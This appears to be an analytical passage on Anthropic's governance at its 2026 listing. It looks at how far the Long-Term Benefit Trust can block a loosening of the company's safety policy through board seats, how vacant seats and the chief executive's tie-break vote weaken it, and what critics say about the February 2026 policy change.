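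The trust chose four of the seven directors, and a change fails if all four oppose it. But directors owe their duties to the company, and may honestly disagree with the trustees who appointed them. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the registration statement expressly denies the trust any authority over strategy or day-to-day management. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it can do so only by choosing directors who will stop them.

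The trustees could also react after the vote by replacing the directors who supported it. New directors could restore the old limits, although they could not undo a release that had already happened. If the account of the designated seat is right, even this remedy could fail:

1. The three directors elected by the founders and the designated director vote to loosen the policy, and win by four to three.
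2. The trustees try to remove the designated director. A lawful vote is not misconduct, so this is a removal without cause.
3. The nominating committee refuses to approve the removal, and the employees vote to keep the director.
4. The trust can still replace its other three directors, but they were already on the losing side.

This works only if at least one director chosen by the trust supports loosening the policy and the employees agree. Both are plausible. The trust may have picked the designated director years earlier, before anyone thought of the change.

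Empty seats make the trust weaker still. Jay Kreps, the first director it elected, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by late October. That left three directors chosen by the trust: Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The other three were Daniela Amodei, the investor Yasmin Razavi and Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Under the September charter, the chief executive had an extra vote to break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so these three could have loosened the policy even if all the trust's directors voted against it. If the listing charter kept this tie-break, the same could happen whenever the trust leaves one of its seats empty.

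The trust has been slow to fill board seats before. It was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce Kreps's election until May 2024. Delay would not weaken a veto, since a change fails if the trustees do nothing.

Some earlier charters limited the trust's directors in another way. According to loops, certain matters in an unpublished agreement needed the approval of either the preferred investors' director or 61 per cent of the board. Three of five directors make up only 60 per cent, so a majority elected by the trust could not approve those matters on their own. The September charter dropped the rule.

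Control over board seats has advantages over a veto, because a friendly board majority can tighten the policy, delay a release that the policy allows or replace the chief executive, and a body with only a veto cannot. The charter also requires Anthropic to tell the trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. loops presumes that this notice is meant to let the trust stop the deal through its directors. A trust with no directors could do little with the notice.

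Anthropic could give the trust both powers. A right to approve looser limits would be safer in the terms of the Class T share than in the policy, because the class vote would protect it as it protects the right to elect directors. If Anthropic only changed "in consultation with" to "with the consent of" in the policy, four directors could change the words back. The six people who can amend the rest of the charter could probably add the right to the share's terms, since it would take nothing away from the trust.

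### The policy change of February 2026

A consent requirement would have covered the changes Anthropic made when it loosened its policy on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0, published that day, removed the company's commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic instead promised regular reports on risk, outside expert review in certain cases and a roadmap of safety goals that it called nonbinding.

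The trust also had at most three of its four directors on the board at the time, because it did not appoint Narasimhan until April. The trustees may have supported the new version, and a trust with a veto might have approved it too. But Anthropic did not need their approval, so outsiders cannot infer from its decision to go ahead whether the trustees would have approved.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* connects the weakening of the policy with money, citing the $30 billion Anthropic raised in the same month and the higher valuation at each loosening. The valuations are weaker evidence than they look, because they rose so steadily that almost any series of changes would fit the pattern. The article's evidence from SaferAI, which grades AI developers' risk management, is more useful. SaferAI had already lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 because a new version of the policy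 replaced measurable limits with vaguer ones. It lowered the score again, to 1.7, a year later.

### The company's reasons and the critics' objections

In its filing, quoted by KSL, Anthropic justifies Class F by saying that the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the company meant the extra votes to help insulate the founders from outside stockholders. This is a reasonable aim for a company that may have to turn down profitable releases. But the extra votes protect the policy from investors, while a consent rule would also restrain the founders.

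The company has also planned for both Class F and Class T to end, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Once Class F is gone, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow down an outsider who tried to take it over. If someone who did not share Anthropic's mission came to hold Class T, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Those provisions are a modest safeguard, because Delaware law gives directors wide freedom to balance the public benefit against profit.

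Critics disagree about the source of the danger. The AI Lab Watch post found no major problem in the charter and counted this as slightly good news, but predicted that most of the stockholders' power over the trust would come from the unpublished agreement. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, asks who can refuse when profit and the mission conflict. If all seven board seats are full, any four directors can refuse a change to the safety policy.

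Mowshowitz has more doubts about the trustees than about the documents. He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The four trustees at the time of the listing were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who leads a global health organisation, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Their backgrounds may suit them to choosing directors. If Anthropic gave them a veto over its risk limits, they would also have to judge whether a revised test for dangerous capabilities was better than the old one. To do so, they would need technical staff who did not report to the company.
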